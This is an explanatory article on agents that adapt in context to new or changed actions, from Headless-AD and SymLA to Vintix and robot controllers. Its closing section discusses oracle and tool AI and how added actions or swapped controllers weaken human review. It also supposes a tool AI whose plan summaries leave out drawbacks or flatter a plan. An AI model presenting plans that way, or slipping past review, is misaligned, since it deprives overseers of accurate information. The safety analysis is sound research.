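Random vectors also have a drawback. Jain and colleagues' embeddings place similar tools close together, so a policy can treat a new trampoline much like an old one before using it. Orthogonal vectors are all equally far apart, so trying "right, right, up" gives the agent no specific information about "up, right, right". Until it tries that action, it can use only what held for all the training actions, such as that none moved it more than three cells.

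### More levers and new moves

Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on 10,000 bandits with 4 to 20 levers each. The training histories came from Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each lever in proportion to the probability that it is the best. They then tested the model on bandits with 20 to 50 levers, giving it 300 pulls. On a scale where random pulling scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, Headless-AD scored 0.97 with 20 levers, 0.98 with 30, 1.00 with 40 and 1.02 with 50. The original Algorithm Distillation, retrained for each number of levers, did worse on the larger sets.

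Headless-AD therefore did as well as its teacher, Thompson sampling, with more than twice as many levers as in training. But Thompson sampling is not a very high standard with that many levers. In Duan and colleagues' experiments with 50 levers and 100 pulls, it earned 64.5, while always pulling the lever with the best record so far earned 78.0 and the Gittins index earned 85.2.

In a harder version, two numbers describe each lever, and the lever's average reward depends on how well they match a state that changes at every step. Headless-AD again trained with 4 to 20 levers, and on larger sets too it did about as well as LinUCB, the algorithm that produced its training data. Algorithm Distillation had trouble learning the larger sets even when Sinii and colleagues retrained it for them.

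In Darkroom, each action moves the agent through a sequence of three basic moves (up, down, left, right or stay), so there are 125 possible actions. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its path crosses the goal. Sinii and colleagues picked 50 actions at random for training and kept the other 75 for testing, and they also tested on new goals. They tried five action sets: the 50 training actions, the same 50 in a new order, 50 unseen actions, all 75 unseen actions, and all 125. Headless-AD succeeded 87 percent of the time on average and did about equally well on all five sets. On the larger sets, it did better than an Algorithm Distillation model retrained for them.

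These results show that a frozen network can learn to use actions it never had in training, but they are weaker evidence that it learns quickly. The agent had 1,000 episodes to adapt in Darkroom, while Q-learning, the simple algorithm that produced its training histories, ran for only 200 episodes per task. Someone who has a new action set and doesn't need frozen weights might do just as well by running Q-learning from scratch.

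The unseen actions also resembled the training ones. The 125 sequences end in only 25 different cells relative to the start, so most test actions end in the same cell as a training action. Sinii and colleagues noticed this and ran another test. The model trained on actions that end 0, 1 or 3 cells away, then had to use actions that end 2 cells away. Its success rate fell slightly but stayed far above random choice. Two cells is still between distances it had trained on, so an entirely new kind of action, such as opening a door, would be a harder test.

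### What each part contributes

Sinii and colleagues also removed or replaced three of the parts in turn. The table's bandit scores use the same scale as before, and its numbers of levers and actions tried are averages over all the action sets.

| Version | Bandit score | Bandit score, 50 levers | Different levers tried | Darkroom success | Different actions tried in Darkroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
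| Headless-AD | 0.98 | 1.02 | 19 | 0.87 | 57 |
| No list of actions | 0.81 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.83 | 55 |
| Squared-error loss | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.25 | 70 |
| Random vectors, not orthogonal | 0.79 | 0.52 | 24 | 0.81 | 56 |

The list of actions matters most in the bandit tasks, where the agent has only 300 pulls. In Darkroom, an agent without the list eventually comes across every action anyway.

The squared-error version is trained to reproduce the next action's vector, and it takes the action whose vector is closest to its output. This probably fails because the recorded agents often explore. If A, B and C are all equally likely to come next, the output with the lowest average error is the average of their vectors, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). That point is equally close to all three, so tiny errors in the output determine which action the agent takes, and it may take the same one every time. In the bandits,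 this version settled on about two levers without having explored the rest. With the contrastive loss, the network can give each action a third of the probability, so the agent explores by sampling.

Vectors that overlap make it harder to pick out a single action. Suppose B's vector were (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0). An output of (3, 0, 0), meant to select A, would then give B a score of 1.8 and a probability of 22 percent. With orthogonal vectors, B's probability would be under 5 percent.

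In Darkroom, Headless-AD tried an average of 57 different actions, across five action sets that averaged 70 actions each. An agent that knows nothing about its actions in advance has to try many of them, but probably fewer than 57. Sinii and colleagues chose each model's settings by adding its final score to the share of available actions it tried, which favoured models that try many actions. Trying an action also doesn't guarantee learning from it, since the squared-error version tried all 70 and did little better than chance.

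### Where the method stops working

There can be only as many mutually orthogonal vectors as each vector has coordinates. In the example with three buttons, the vectors had three coordinates, so a fourth button's vector could not be orthogonal to all the others. Longer vectors raise this limit, which applies only to actions available at the same time. A shop that offers 500 of its 10,000 products in each session would therefore need 500 coordinates.

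The length of the input is a more serious constraint. In Darkroom the input held 100 steps, so an agent with 125 actions could never see the results of all of them at once. It can still succeed by repeating an action that worked. But a robot that needs several new actions for one job has to keep the effects of all of them in its input, and long episodes fill the input quickly. Laskin and colleagues named long episodes as the main limitation of the original method, and Headless-AD has the same limitation.

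Both methods also assume that each action keeps the same effect while the agent adapts. Suppose someone swaps the wires of A and C after the robot has settled on C. The next press of C takes the robot west, but its input still contains several steps in which C took it east. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, argue that an agent whose environment has changed like this has to judge which parts of its input are still valid. They list changes in what actions do among the problems that tests in unchanging environments tend to miss. Headless-AD is not trained to handle such changes, because every action keeps its effect throughout each training history.

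All the experiments with Headless-AD used bandits or small grids, where a wrong action does little harm. Sinii and colleagues warn that elsewhere the agent might take harmful actions before it learns what they do. They also ask whether the approach works in more complex environments, and for discrete actions this is still largely unknown. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes a related agent, OmniRL, that also adapts only through its input. It trained on a very large number of random decision processes with discrete actions, but these are artificial tasks too. The larger agent in *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained on 209 tasks, but it uses continuous controls and has a separate input and output network for each format of action.

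### Making the network itself indifferent to order

Before Headless-AD, Kirsch and colleagues built SymLA, an agent whose network structure also makes it unaffected by the order in which actions are listed. An ordinary layer has one weight for each pair of an input and an output. SymLA replaces every weight with a tiny recurrent network. The tiny networks share the same parameters, but each has its own hidden state. Each one receives the latest reward, a message from its input, and a message from its output that includes whether the agent has just taken that output's action. An action's score is the sum of the messages from all the tiny networks attached to it.

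Suppose the grid robot's inputs are its two coordinates. With four moves it needs eight tiny networks, and a fifth move adds two more. The new networks need no training because they use the same parameters as the others. Swapping two moves only swaps the roles of two identical sets of networks, so the agent has no built-in preference for either move. It has to learn how the moves differ from what happens when it tries them, and it stores what it learns in the networks' hidden states.

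Kirsch and colleagues tested SymLA on bandits with a different number of levers than in training. It generally worked well, except when it was trained only with two levers and learned a specialised strategy that didn't transfer well to more. They also trained it on three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, and then shuffled both the observations and the controls. SymLA did as well as before, while an RL²-type recurrent agent failed.

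An agent like SymLA, which assumes nothing about its actions and observations, copes better with change but has to relearn things that a more specialised agent has already learned. Kirsch and colleagues showed this in another experiment, using a small grid with a heart worth +1 and a trap worth −1. The RL² agent went straight for the heart in every episode, while SymLA started with a reward near zero and had to learn from experience which object was which. When they swapped the rewards, the RL² agent kept collecting the heart and lost points, but SymLA learned the new rule.

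SymLA also takes a lot of computation. Each of its tiny networks has a hidden state of 16 numbers, so if it has as many tiny networks as an ordinary recurrent agent has weights, it runs about 256 times slower, though it may need fewer networks than that. Headless-AD avoids this by using a standard transformer. Sinii and colleagues consider their approach simpler for that reason, but they did not test it against SymLA. SymLA, however, is also unaffected by the order of its observations, whereas Headless-AD randomises only the actions.

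### Language models with unlabelled controls

Language models also adapt to what is in their input, and in 2026 several groups tested them with controls whose effects they had to discover. The best-known test is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In each game, the player has up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell of a 64-by-64 grid, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

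The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to *Memento 3* (2026), which describes a system built for these games, a completed level earns the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, up to a maximum of 1.15. An AI that takes 40 actions where people take 20 gets a quarter of the credit. Trying every control many times therefore lowers the score, but thinking does not, because only actions in the game count.

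Results improved quickly. In May, *MAP* (2026) reported that Claude 4.6 Opus still scored close to zero with a standard prompting method. By July, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.3 percent on the 25 public games on its own, and 85.1 percent inside a system described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). The system has the model write a small program that predicts each action's effect on the game. Every turn, it compares the prediction with what happened and corrects the program if they differ. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to search for a plan without taking any actions in the game. Headless-AD also learns from the effects of its actions, but never writes down a rule it could check.

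The games are a poor test of how hard unlabelled controls are to learn, because the player also has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the number of controls small so that the difficulty would lie in the logic of the games. The 25 games are also public, so developers could study them while building their systems.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the controls themselves. Its agents get software tools with meaningless names such as "fn_614f" and a limited number of actions to find out what the tools do and complete a series of tasks. If an agent calls a tool with the wrong inputs, an error message lists the inputs the tool requires. What the agent learns in one task stays in its input for the next. The main finding is that agents can gather information about new tools but don't use it well, and they keep searching exhaustively even when what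 they have already worked out points to the next step.

*Show-Harness* (2026) had Gemini-3.1 Pro control a robot arm that had to put a block or a banana on a plate, using six actions that each move the arm in one direction. When the actions were named with arbitrary symbols but had written explanations, the model did nearly as well as with meaningful names and explanations. Without the explanations, it had to try each symbol and compare the camera images from before and after. It then succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials, and 23.3 percent of its conclusions about the symbols were correct, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing among six directions.

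The model evidently didn't need familiar action names, since it could use arbitrary ones once it had their meanings. It had trouble identifying what each action had done. Headless-AD didn't have this problem in the main Darkroom test, where it received its exact coordinates after every action. It also did well in a version that gave it a picture of the grid, but the picture marked its position in red. A small movement of a robot arm is much harder to detect in a camera image.

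## Adapting to controllers that change what a command does

Headless-AD gives each action its own random vector, so it only works when the actions can be listed. Most robots' actions can't be, because a command is a set of numbers, such as a target angle for each joint, and there are infinitely many such sets. If an engineer replaces the controller, changes its stiffness or rewires a motor, the same numbers produce a different movement. But such a change usually affects all commands in a related way, so an agent can learn from a few trials or recordings what many other commands now do.

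### Matching the force of a command

The six types of controller that Yang and colleagues studied share one basic rule for turning a command into motor forces. For a robot's hand moving along a line, it is

F = K(x* − x) + D(v* − v) + F₀

Here x and v are the hand's current position and velocity, and x* and v* are the targets in the command. K is the stiffness, D is the damping, and F₀ cancels gravity and the effects of the arm's motion. For a whole arm, the positions become joint angles, the forces become torques, and K and D become matrices.

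Suppose a new controller has stiffness K′ and damping D′. To get the same force with the same target velocity, the target position has to change to

x*′ = x + [K(x* − x) + (D − D′)(v* − v)] / K′

If the target is 10 cm ahead of the hand and the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the first term of the rule gives a force of 10 newtons. If the stiffness doubles and the damping stays the same, a target 5 cm ahead gives the same force. If the damping also doubles, from 10 to 20 newton-seconds per metre, and the hand is moving 0.1 metres per second slower than its target velocity, the damping adds an extra newton. The first term then has to supply only 9 newtons, so the target has to be 4.5 cm ahead.

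The forces match only at that instant. If an obstacle pushes the hand back by 1 cm, the gap on the old controller grows from 10 to 11 cm and the force rises by 1 newton. On the stiffer controller, the gap grows from 5 to 6 cm and the force rises by 2 newtons. Even with the converted command, the arm's force therefore rises twice as much for each centimeter it is pushed back.

The conversion also requires the settings of both controllers. An engineer who doesn't have them can estimate them from a record of commands and the resulting movements, a process called system identification. According to the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a demonstration of the task may not be enough for this, because the record has to show how commands affect the current robot. The robot's sensor readings can also be misleading if a joint sensor has an offset. They can match the commands while the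 arm is in the wrong place, and only a camera will reveal the error.

### Training with scrambled controls

Instead of calculating the conversion, an agent can learn to discover what its commands do. To teach this, the training program can multiply every command by a random matrix before it reaches the robot, a method called random projection. For a command a with two numbers, the robot might receive

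a′ = Ma, where M = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

The command (1, 0) then reaches the robot as (0.6, 0.8), and (0, 1) reaches it as (−0.8, 0.6). Once the agent has worked out the effects of these two commands, it can calculate that (2, 1) will arrive as (0.4, 2.2) without trying it. The agent can't make this kind of calculation with Headless-AD's orthogonal vectors.

Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, scrambled the observations as well, so their agent also had to learn what its sensor readings meant. At the start of each episode, the program picked one of six simulated control tasks and drew two new matrices. One turned the observation into 12 numbers, and the other turned the agent's two-number command into as many numbers as the robot needed. Because the matrices changed every episode, the network could not store the meaning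 of a command in its weights. Keeping the observation and command sizes fixed also let one network control robots with different numbers of sensors and motors.

The network was a structured state space model, which works like a recurrent network but trains faster on long sequences. It did well on the training tasks with new matrices, although it had to infer which task it faced from the rewards and the scrambled observations. It also did better than an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Lu and colleagues then tested it on five other tasks without further training. It transferred well to some but failed to swing up a pendulum, a task with unfamiliar observations, actions and rewards.

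Louis Kirsch, who had led the work on SymLA, tested whether scrambled controls could help an agent transfer from one robot to very different ones. The 2023 workshop paper *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* introduced the agent, and *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes it in detail. Kirsch recorded PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as it learned to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. He then made many versions of these records by using random matrices to turn each observation into 64 numbers and each action into 16. He trained a transformer on them much as in Algorithm Distillation, but had it predict actions from a later, better stage of PPO's training to try to make it improve faster than PPO had.

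With its weights frozen, the transformer improved by trial and error on three simulated robots that were not in its training data: an arm that reaches for a target, a two-legged runner and a cart that balances a pole. It tended to improve in fewer steps than PPO but levelled off at much lower performance. The transformer had learned something general about learning to control a robot, but not enough to replace ordinary training. Kirsch did not expect it to transfer this way without the random matrices, though he reports no test of that on these three robots. In a related test without the matrices, an agent trained only to walk in one direction could not learn to walk in the other.

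Agents can also overfit to the random matrices. In *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025) trained agents on several small tasks and tested them on one they had held back. With ordinary random matrices, performance on two of the held-back tasks eventually declined as training continued. They then built the observation matrices by multiplying matrices from a small shared set, so that different observation matrices had factors in common. On a held-back pole-balancing task, this raised the best average return from 2.90 to 4.08 with one type of network. They did not change how the program scrambled the actions, so it is unknown whether the same method would help an agent with unfamiliar commands.

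Applying a random matrix to an arm's target position can imitate crossed wires or a motor that runs backwards, but it can't fully imitate a stiffer controller, because stiffness also determines how strongly the arm resists being moved, which the matrix doesn't change. *LocoFormer* (2025) varied the physics directly by training an agent on a large set of computer-generated robots with legs or wheels, whose controller settings, inertia and joint limits differed widely. Earlier agents of this kind kept only a few hundred milliseconds of experience in their input, while this one kept far more, including earlier trials. After training, it controlled several real robots that were not in its training data.

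### Vintix and its separate input and output layers

Random projections force an agent to relearn what every command does, even when most commands still work as before. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) instead trained one transformer on 87 simulated tasks from four domains: walking robots, a robot arm, a pair of robotic hands and an industrial process. Tasks whose observations and actions have the same format form a group with its own encoder and decoder. The encoder turns observations, actions and rewards into vectors for the transformer, and the decoder turns the transformer's output into a command. Within a group, the model receives no task label, so it has to infer the task from experience.

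Vintix trains by Algorithm Distillation, which needs records of agents improving. Collecting these for 87 tasks would have been slow, so Polubarov and colleagues made artificial ones by adding noise to a skilled policy:

a = (1 − ε)·a_skilled + ε·u

Here u is a random command, and ε falls from 1 to 0 over the record. The behaviour therefore goes from random to skilled, much as it would if an agent were learning.

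Vintix adapted to moderate changes in what its commands did. When Polubarov and colleagues changed gravity by 10 percent or made the simulated air thicker, it came close to the skilled policy, although it needed more episodes. It did much worse on new tasks, reaching 47 percent of the skilled policy's score at unlocking a door with the arm and 31 percent at opening one with the hands. On other new tasks it did no better than random commands, and sometimes worse. The researchers concluded that Vintix was "not yet capable" of handling significantly new tasks.

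Polubarov and colleagues' second model, Vintix II, has 928 million weights, about three times as many as their first. They trained it on 209 tasks from 10 domains, which also include driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and held back another 46 tasks for testing. The model learns from a set of past experiences in random order and must predict what a skilled policy would do in a given situation.

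With up to 2,500 steps of skilled behaviour in its input, Vintix II did very well on the held-back tasks in several domains. On a scale where random commands score 0 and the skilled policy scores 100, it scored 102 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and 100 in ControlGym, a collection of control problems. It scored 92 in SinerGym and 78 in CityLearn, both of which involve managing energy in buildings. Without demonstrations, it started with an empty input and learned from its own attempts. It did about as well this way in 8 of the 10 domains, but worse in the robot arm and robotic hand domains. Polubarov and colleagues think its ability to explore is still limited.

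These scores are only weak evidence that Vintix II can discover what a changed command does. Each experience in its input contains an observation, an action and a reward, but not the observation that followed, so the model has little direct evidence of what the action did. Polubarov and colleagues left out the next observation because including it made no difference, which suggests the tasks mostly required the model to find out what to aim for rather than how its commands worked. In most domains, giving the model more than 500 steps of demonstration didn't help, so many of the held-back tasks may have been close to training tasks.

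The separate encoders and decoders also limit which new robots the model can control. A decoder for a robot with six motors always outputs six numbers, and the model has learned what each one does. If an engineer adds a seventh motor and no group has a matching format, the model has no decoder for the new robot, just as the grid robot's network has no weights for a fifth move. Polubarov and colleagues say their models can't transfer to entirely new domains without independence from the input and output dimensions, which they call an open problem.

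Another way to adapt is to leave the policy alone and change only how its decisions become commands. In *In-Context Policy Adaptation via Cross-Domain Skill Diffusion*, Yoo, Kim and Woo (2025) built a policy that picks an abstract skill and an adapter that turns the skill into commands. Other methods retrain a similar translator, but this adapter adjusts by reading at most five recordings from the changed environment. In simulated robot-arm tasks with the strongest disturbance of the commands, the system succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the next best method. In the strongest wind, it succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent. The design works best when the same skills are still appropriate after the change, but a new controller may call for a different skill.

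### Why dynamics are not enough

With a compliant arm, a person can press a USB plug against the port and move it sideways until it slips in. With a stiff arm, the plug jams this way, so the person has to line it up before touching the port. The force-matching formula can take a recording of the first method and calculate commands that produce the same forces on the stiff arm, but it cannot turn the recording into a different method.

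Yang and colleagues express this as a difference between two probabilities:

p_c(o′ | o, a) and p(a | o, ℓ, c)

The first is the probability that action a leads from observation o to observation o′ with controller c. The second is the probability that an expert doing task ℓ with that controller takes action a. System identification estimates the first, but the robot needs the second. An agent with a reward and an accurate model of contact could in principle use the first to plan a good method. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained imitates people instead of planning, so it has to learn its method from their examples.

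To measure how much the method matters, researchers had a robot wipe a whiteboard in two ways at different levels of stiffness and damping. At low stiffness, pressing into the board worked 80 to 90 percent of the time, while carefully tracing the surface worked 15 to 25 percent. At high stiffness, tracing worked 75 to 85 percent of the time, and pressing produced too much force.

The robot's behaviour also depends on the policy. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes two experiments in which the reward deliberately favoured behaviour opposite to the controller's. One policy trained on a compliant controller while random forces pushed the robot, and was rewarded for staying close to a fixed position. It learned to push back, so the robot behaved stiffly. Another policy trained on a stiff controller, with a penalty for abrupt corrections, and learned to give way smoothly. A policy can therefore partly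 compensate for its controller, but these policies learned to do so by training on the controller they would use.

### Learning a method from recordings

Yang and colleagues built a policy that infers how to use a new controller from recordings of an expert using it, even if the expert was doing a different task. They used a WidowX, a small robot arm, and collected demonstrations of four tasks: wiping a whiteboard, plugging in a USB connector, opening a tap and throwing a block. Experts performed each task 30 times with each of 24 controllers (six types at four settings each), for a total of 2,880 demonstrations. The controllers take position or velocity targets for either the joints or the hand.

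A camera image doesn't show which controller is active. A policy that trains on all the demonstrations together therefore learns a mixture of methods, some of which fail with any given controller. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues gave the policy two more inputs, a short written description of the controller and three recordings of an expert using it. The process has three steps:

1. The program samples 128 moments from the recordings. For each, it takes the camera image, the position of the joints, the command and the position the joints then reached.
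2. An encoder compresses these into 256 vectors. It does this once, before the task starts, so the robot can still react quickly.
3. A large pretrained robot model reads the vectors together with the current camera images, the instruction and the description of the controller, and outputs the next 20 commands.

In training, the recordings came from the same task and controller as the demonstration the policy had to imitate, but never included that demonstration. No training example therefore required the policy to apply a recording of one task to another. The encoder and the policy trained together by ordinary imitation.

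In the first test, the policy had trained on the task and on the controller, but not on the two together. Yang and colleagues also tested versions that received different information about the controller, and repeated the test after adding five demonstrations of the new combination. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Information about the controller | No demonstrations of the combination | Five demonstrations |
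|---|---|---|
| Written description | 12 | 34 |
| Measured dynamics | 27 | 47 |
| Expert recordings of another task | 50 | 69 |
| Expert recordings of the same task | 75 | not reported |

The last row is an upper bound because it uses recordings of the combination that the other rows lack. Measuring the controller's dynamics more than doubled the success rate compared with describing the controller, so knowing what commands do was useful. But recordings of an expert doing a different task were much more useful, and they still helped when the policy also had a few demonstrations of the target task.

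Another test excluded one type of controller at a time from all the training tasks. With expert recordings, the policy succeeded in 50.3 percent of trials, compared with 17.5 percent for a policy trained on the pooled demonstrations without information about the controller. Success improved both with controllers that simply follow a position and with those that give way on contact. For example, it rose from 28 to 62 percent with joint-position control and from 23 to 48 percent with compliant control of the hand. When a familiar controller type was given four unfamiliar combinations of stiffness and damping, the policy succeeded in 52 percent of trials, compared with 28.5 percent for pooled training.

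The force-matching formula helped only when combined with the expert recordings. Yang and colleagues used it to convert each demonstration for other controllers, which gave the policy more training data. When they added only the converted data, success fell from 24 to 15 percent. The conversion changes the commands but not the method, so the data for one controller now included both pressing and tracing, and the policy had no basis for choosing between them. Adding the recordings as well raised success to 47 percent, and a written description raised it to 50 percent.

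### What the recordings contribute

The most useful parts of the recordings were the moments when the robot touched something. The policy succeeded in 50 percent of trials when it received only those moments, and about as often when it received enough evenly spaced samples from whole recordings. With recordings of the arm moving freely through the air, it succeeded in only 30 percent of trials, however long the recordings were. It also succeeded in 30 percent when it received joint positions without camera images.

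The moments of contact may matter because they show how the expert changed method to suit the controller, which is the explanation Yang and colleagues favour. But these moments also show how the controller behaves in contact, which is part of its dynamics and can't be learned from free movement. The advantage of 50 over 27 percent may therefore come partly from better information about the dynamics. A comparison with recordings of unskilled contact would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

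A smaller experiment supports the first explanation. Yang and colleagues gave the policy an expert's recordings of inserting a tool bit, a task outside its training data, and had it try to plug in a USB connector with the same compliant controller. When the plug met resistance, the arm gave way and kept gentle contact while jiggling it, as the expert had done with the tool bit. It succeeded in 35 percent of trials, 78 percent of its success rate with USB recordings. With 20 trials per condition, the difference is about two trials, so it isn't clear how much the change of task lowered the success rate. The two tasks are also much more alike than wiping a board and throwing a block.

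All of these results come from one type of robot model in one laboratory. Yang and colleagues also note that the conversion formula may not work for admittance controllers, which measure the force on the robot and respond with a movement. The policy needs no retraining for a new controller, but it does need recordings of an expert performing some task with that controller, and these can't be made until someone has learned to use the new actuator.

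Some large robot models adapt from the robot's own experience instead. The model in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reads a window of its recent observations and actions from the same episode. A model trained this way may learn simply to repeat its recent actions, which fails when those actions were unusual or ambiguous. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a method that keeps whole earlier attempts and their rewards in the input, so the robot can also learn whether its actions worked. This improved success in simulation and on real robots, including on some tasks outside its training. The method needs no expert, but the robot has to make its own mistakes. With a stiff arm, it could jam a USB plug before learning to line it up first.

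## What a fixed action set protects against, and what these methods change

The methods above weaken the argument that a narrow agent is safe because people have read its whole list of actions. That argument draws on a debate about systems far more capable than a grid robot. Some writers in that debate proposed that a very intelligent program should not act at all.

### Programs that only answer

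In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined one such proposal, the Oracle AI, a program that acts on the world only by answering questions. They saw it as a narrower alternative to making a superintelligent system safe in general, which had proved harder than expected. They found that even this narrower approach presents considerable challenges.

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a different distinction, between tools and agents. Karnofsky, then a head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the risks of AI, for neglecting this distinction. Both tools and agents calculate which action would score best on some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leaves the decision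 to a person. For example, Google Maps scores routes and shows the best one, but the user drives. Karnofsky thought such a tool would be safer than an oracle as usually imagined, which he described as an agent trapped in a box, because a tool has no goal that would give it a reason to deceive anyone.

A pure tool has no list of actions, but Karnofsky suggested that one needing more data could have a "pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" for collecting it, such as queries to Google, and could explain to people why it recommended collecting anything else. Programmers might later let it skip particular steps of human review, once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. This is close to the argument for a fixed action set, in which people choose a short list, check it beforehand and relax the checks only after testing.

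The testing provides less assurance if the list can grow. A good record with ten kinds of query is evidence about an eleventh only if the eleventh works much like the others. A safety decision would then depend on the same assumption that Chandak and colleagues made to help their agent learn.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, argued in the discussion under Karnofsky's post that the labels "tool" and "agent" matter less than they seem to. In his view, if a sufficiently advanced AI goes wrong, the failure looks much the same whichever its builders intended, because the fault is in the mathematics of what it optimises. He didn't deny that tools might be somewhat safer. Likewise, a short list of actions can limit the damage from a badly chosen reward, but it can't correct the reward.

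### Access, competence and review

Limiting the grid robot to four actions provides several protections that can fail separately. One is the access limit, which means an agent can't issue a command that nobody has connected. Until an engineer connects an arm that opens doors, the robot can't open one, however good its policy is. The access limit is also the main protection in the proposal for an Oracle AI.

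Once the engineer has connected the arm, a standard policy also needs a new output to control it. That output starts out untrained, so the robot may move the arm aimlessly but won't plan a route through a door. This competence limit is a by-product of the standard network design and wasn't intended as a safeguard, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't rely on it.

Researchers who study changing action sets treat the same property as a defect. Chandak and colleagues point out that an agent could ignore new actions and keep using the old ones, but they reject this as "myopic" because the agent would miss the reward that the new actions make possible. However, a safety engineer would want the agent to ignore the new arm if nobody has checked it yet.

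The competence limit protects against skilled harm but not against accidents. A robot arm that moves at random can injure someone, and one trained with a penalty for hitting people would probably be safer. Chandak and colleagues expect performance to drop when new actions are added, because the agent doesn't know when to use them. They designed LAICA, their partial retraining method, to make that drop smaller. Removing the competence limit can therefore prevent some accidents while making the agent better at whatever earns reward, including things its designers didn't intend.

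The remaining protection is that people have checked every available action before the agent can take it. Karnofsky's tool allows stronger review, because a person sees each complete plan. With a fixed action set, people check the four moves once, and the robot can then combine them in any way.

Both kinds depend on what the reviewers get to see. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, imagines a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and lists two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Choosing between those is easy, but it would be harder if a plan's summary left out a drawback that matters to people, or described the plan in the most attractive way, as it might. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes this point and credits it to Stuart Armstrong.

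### What each method changes

All the methods still need someone to connect the new action. Jain and colleagues give their policy a list of available actions and a set of recordings, and assume that both come from outside. In LAICA's setting, new actions arrive through an external process that the agent doesn't control. Headless-AD, which learns what unlabelled actions do by trying them, can use an action only after someone has put it on the list. The access limit is therefore the same for all the methods, but they differ in how they affect the other two protections.

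| Method | What a person still has to do | Competence limit | Advance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and a scoring policy | Connect the action, then describe or record it | Weak for actions like the training ones, stronger for new classes | Recording is an occasion for a check |
| Partial retraining | Connect the action and allow the agent to explore | Lasts until the agent has retrained | Retraining is an occasion for a check, but can start automatically |
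| Trying unlabelled actions | Connect the action and add it to the list | Lasts for the trials the agent needs | No step requires anyone to know what the action does |
| Adapting to a new controller | Install the controller and, for some methods, supply recordings | Partly weakened | The list of commands stays the same, so a check on new entries misses the change |

With embeddings, somebody usually has to record an action before the agent can use it, and could review it at the same time. But a reviewer who watches only the recordings will miss whatever they leave out. For example, the recordings of the skill that leaks fuel don't show the leak, so neither the reviewer nor the policy could detect it. A person may also not always be involved in the recording. Jain and colleagues list agents that collect their own recordings in the physical world as future research.

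LAICA needs no recordings, and its published algorithm has no step for human approval. When the action set changes, the agent starts exploring and retrains its translator. An operator who wants an approval step has to add one. With a standard network, someone has to rebuild the output layer to add actions, so the change is hard to miss.

Headless-AD requires even less, because an engineer can add a random vector to the list without knowing what the action does, and the agent will learn that by itself. Sinii and colleagues warn that strong safeguards are needed to stop unauthorised users from adding harmful actions. A vector does nothing on its own, so an attacker would also have to link it to a command that the system will carry out. The safeguards therefore have to cover these links as well as the list.

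Changing the controller bypasses review in a different way, because nobody adds an action. If reviewers approved the command "move the target 10 cm ahead" for a compliant arm and someone later doubles the stiffness, the command is still formally approved, but the arm now pushes twice as hard. To catch this, reviewers would have to check the command and controller together.

Removing an action can also have less effect than the operator expects. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their design could cope with a missing action by choosing the available one with the most similar effect. This helps when a motor breaks, but their examples of removed actions include a banned product. If the product was banned because of its effects, the closest substitute might do the same harm, so whoever bans an action would also have to check actions with similar effects.

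Some agents add actions to the list themselves. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent can combine basic commands into reusable skills, called options, which Chandak and colleagues count as new actions. The agent's access to the motors is still limited, because every option consists of commands it already had. But a review of only the basic commands does not cover the options.

### A bound on extra harm

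Theorem 1 of Chandak and colleagues bounds how much reward an agent can lose because some actions haven't arrived yet. The same proof can bound how much harm new actions make possible. They don't discuss harm, so the second bound is an inference from their proof.

Suppose each state s has a harm H(s) between 0 and H_max, and a policy's total harm is the expected sum of H over time, discounted by γ like reward. We can turn the most harmful policy that the enlarged action set allows into one that uses only old actions by replacing each new action with the nearest old one. If every new action is within ε of an old one, each replacement changes the next-state probabilities by at most ρε in total, where ρ is the constant from the smoothness assumption.

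From there, the proof uses only two properties of reward: it depends on the state alone, and its size has a limit. Harm as defined here has both. The replacements therefore reduce total harm by at most γρεH_max/(1 − γ)², and the resulting policy uses only old actions. It follows that

(worst harm with the new actions) − (worst harm without them) ≤ γρεH_max / (1 − γ)²

The limit is in fact half of this, because the theorem allows for negative rewards and harm is never negative. Subtracting H_max/2 from the harm in every state doesn't change the differences between policies, and the shifted harm is at most H_max/2 in absolute value.

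With ρ = 1, ε = 0.01, H_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the halved bound is 0.45, while total harm can be as high as 10. If the worst policy with the old actions causes harm of 3, the worst policy with the new ones causes at most 3.45. The bound is much weaker at γ = 0.99, where it is 49.5 out of a possible 100.

Branwen argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act. Similarly, a policy can always ignore actions added to its list, so adding them never lowers the highest possible reward or the greatest possible harm.

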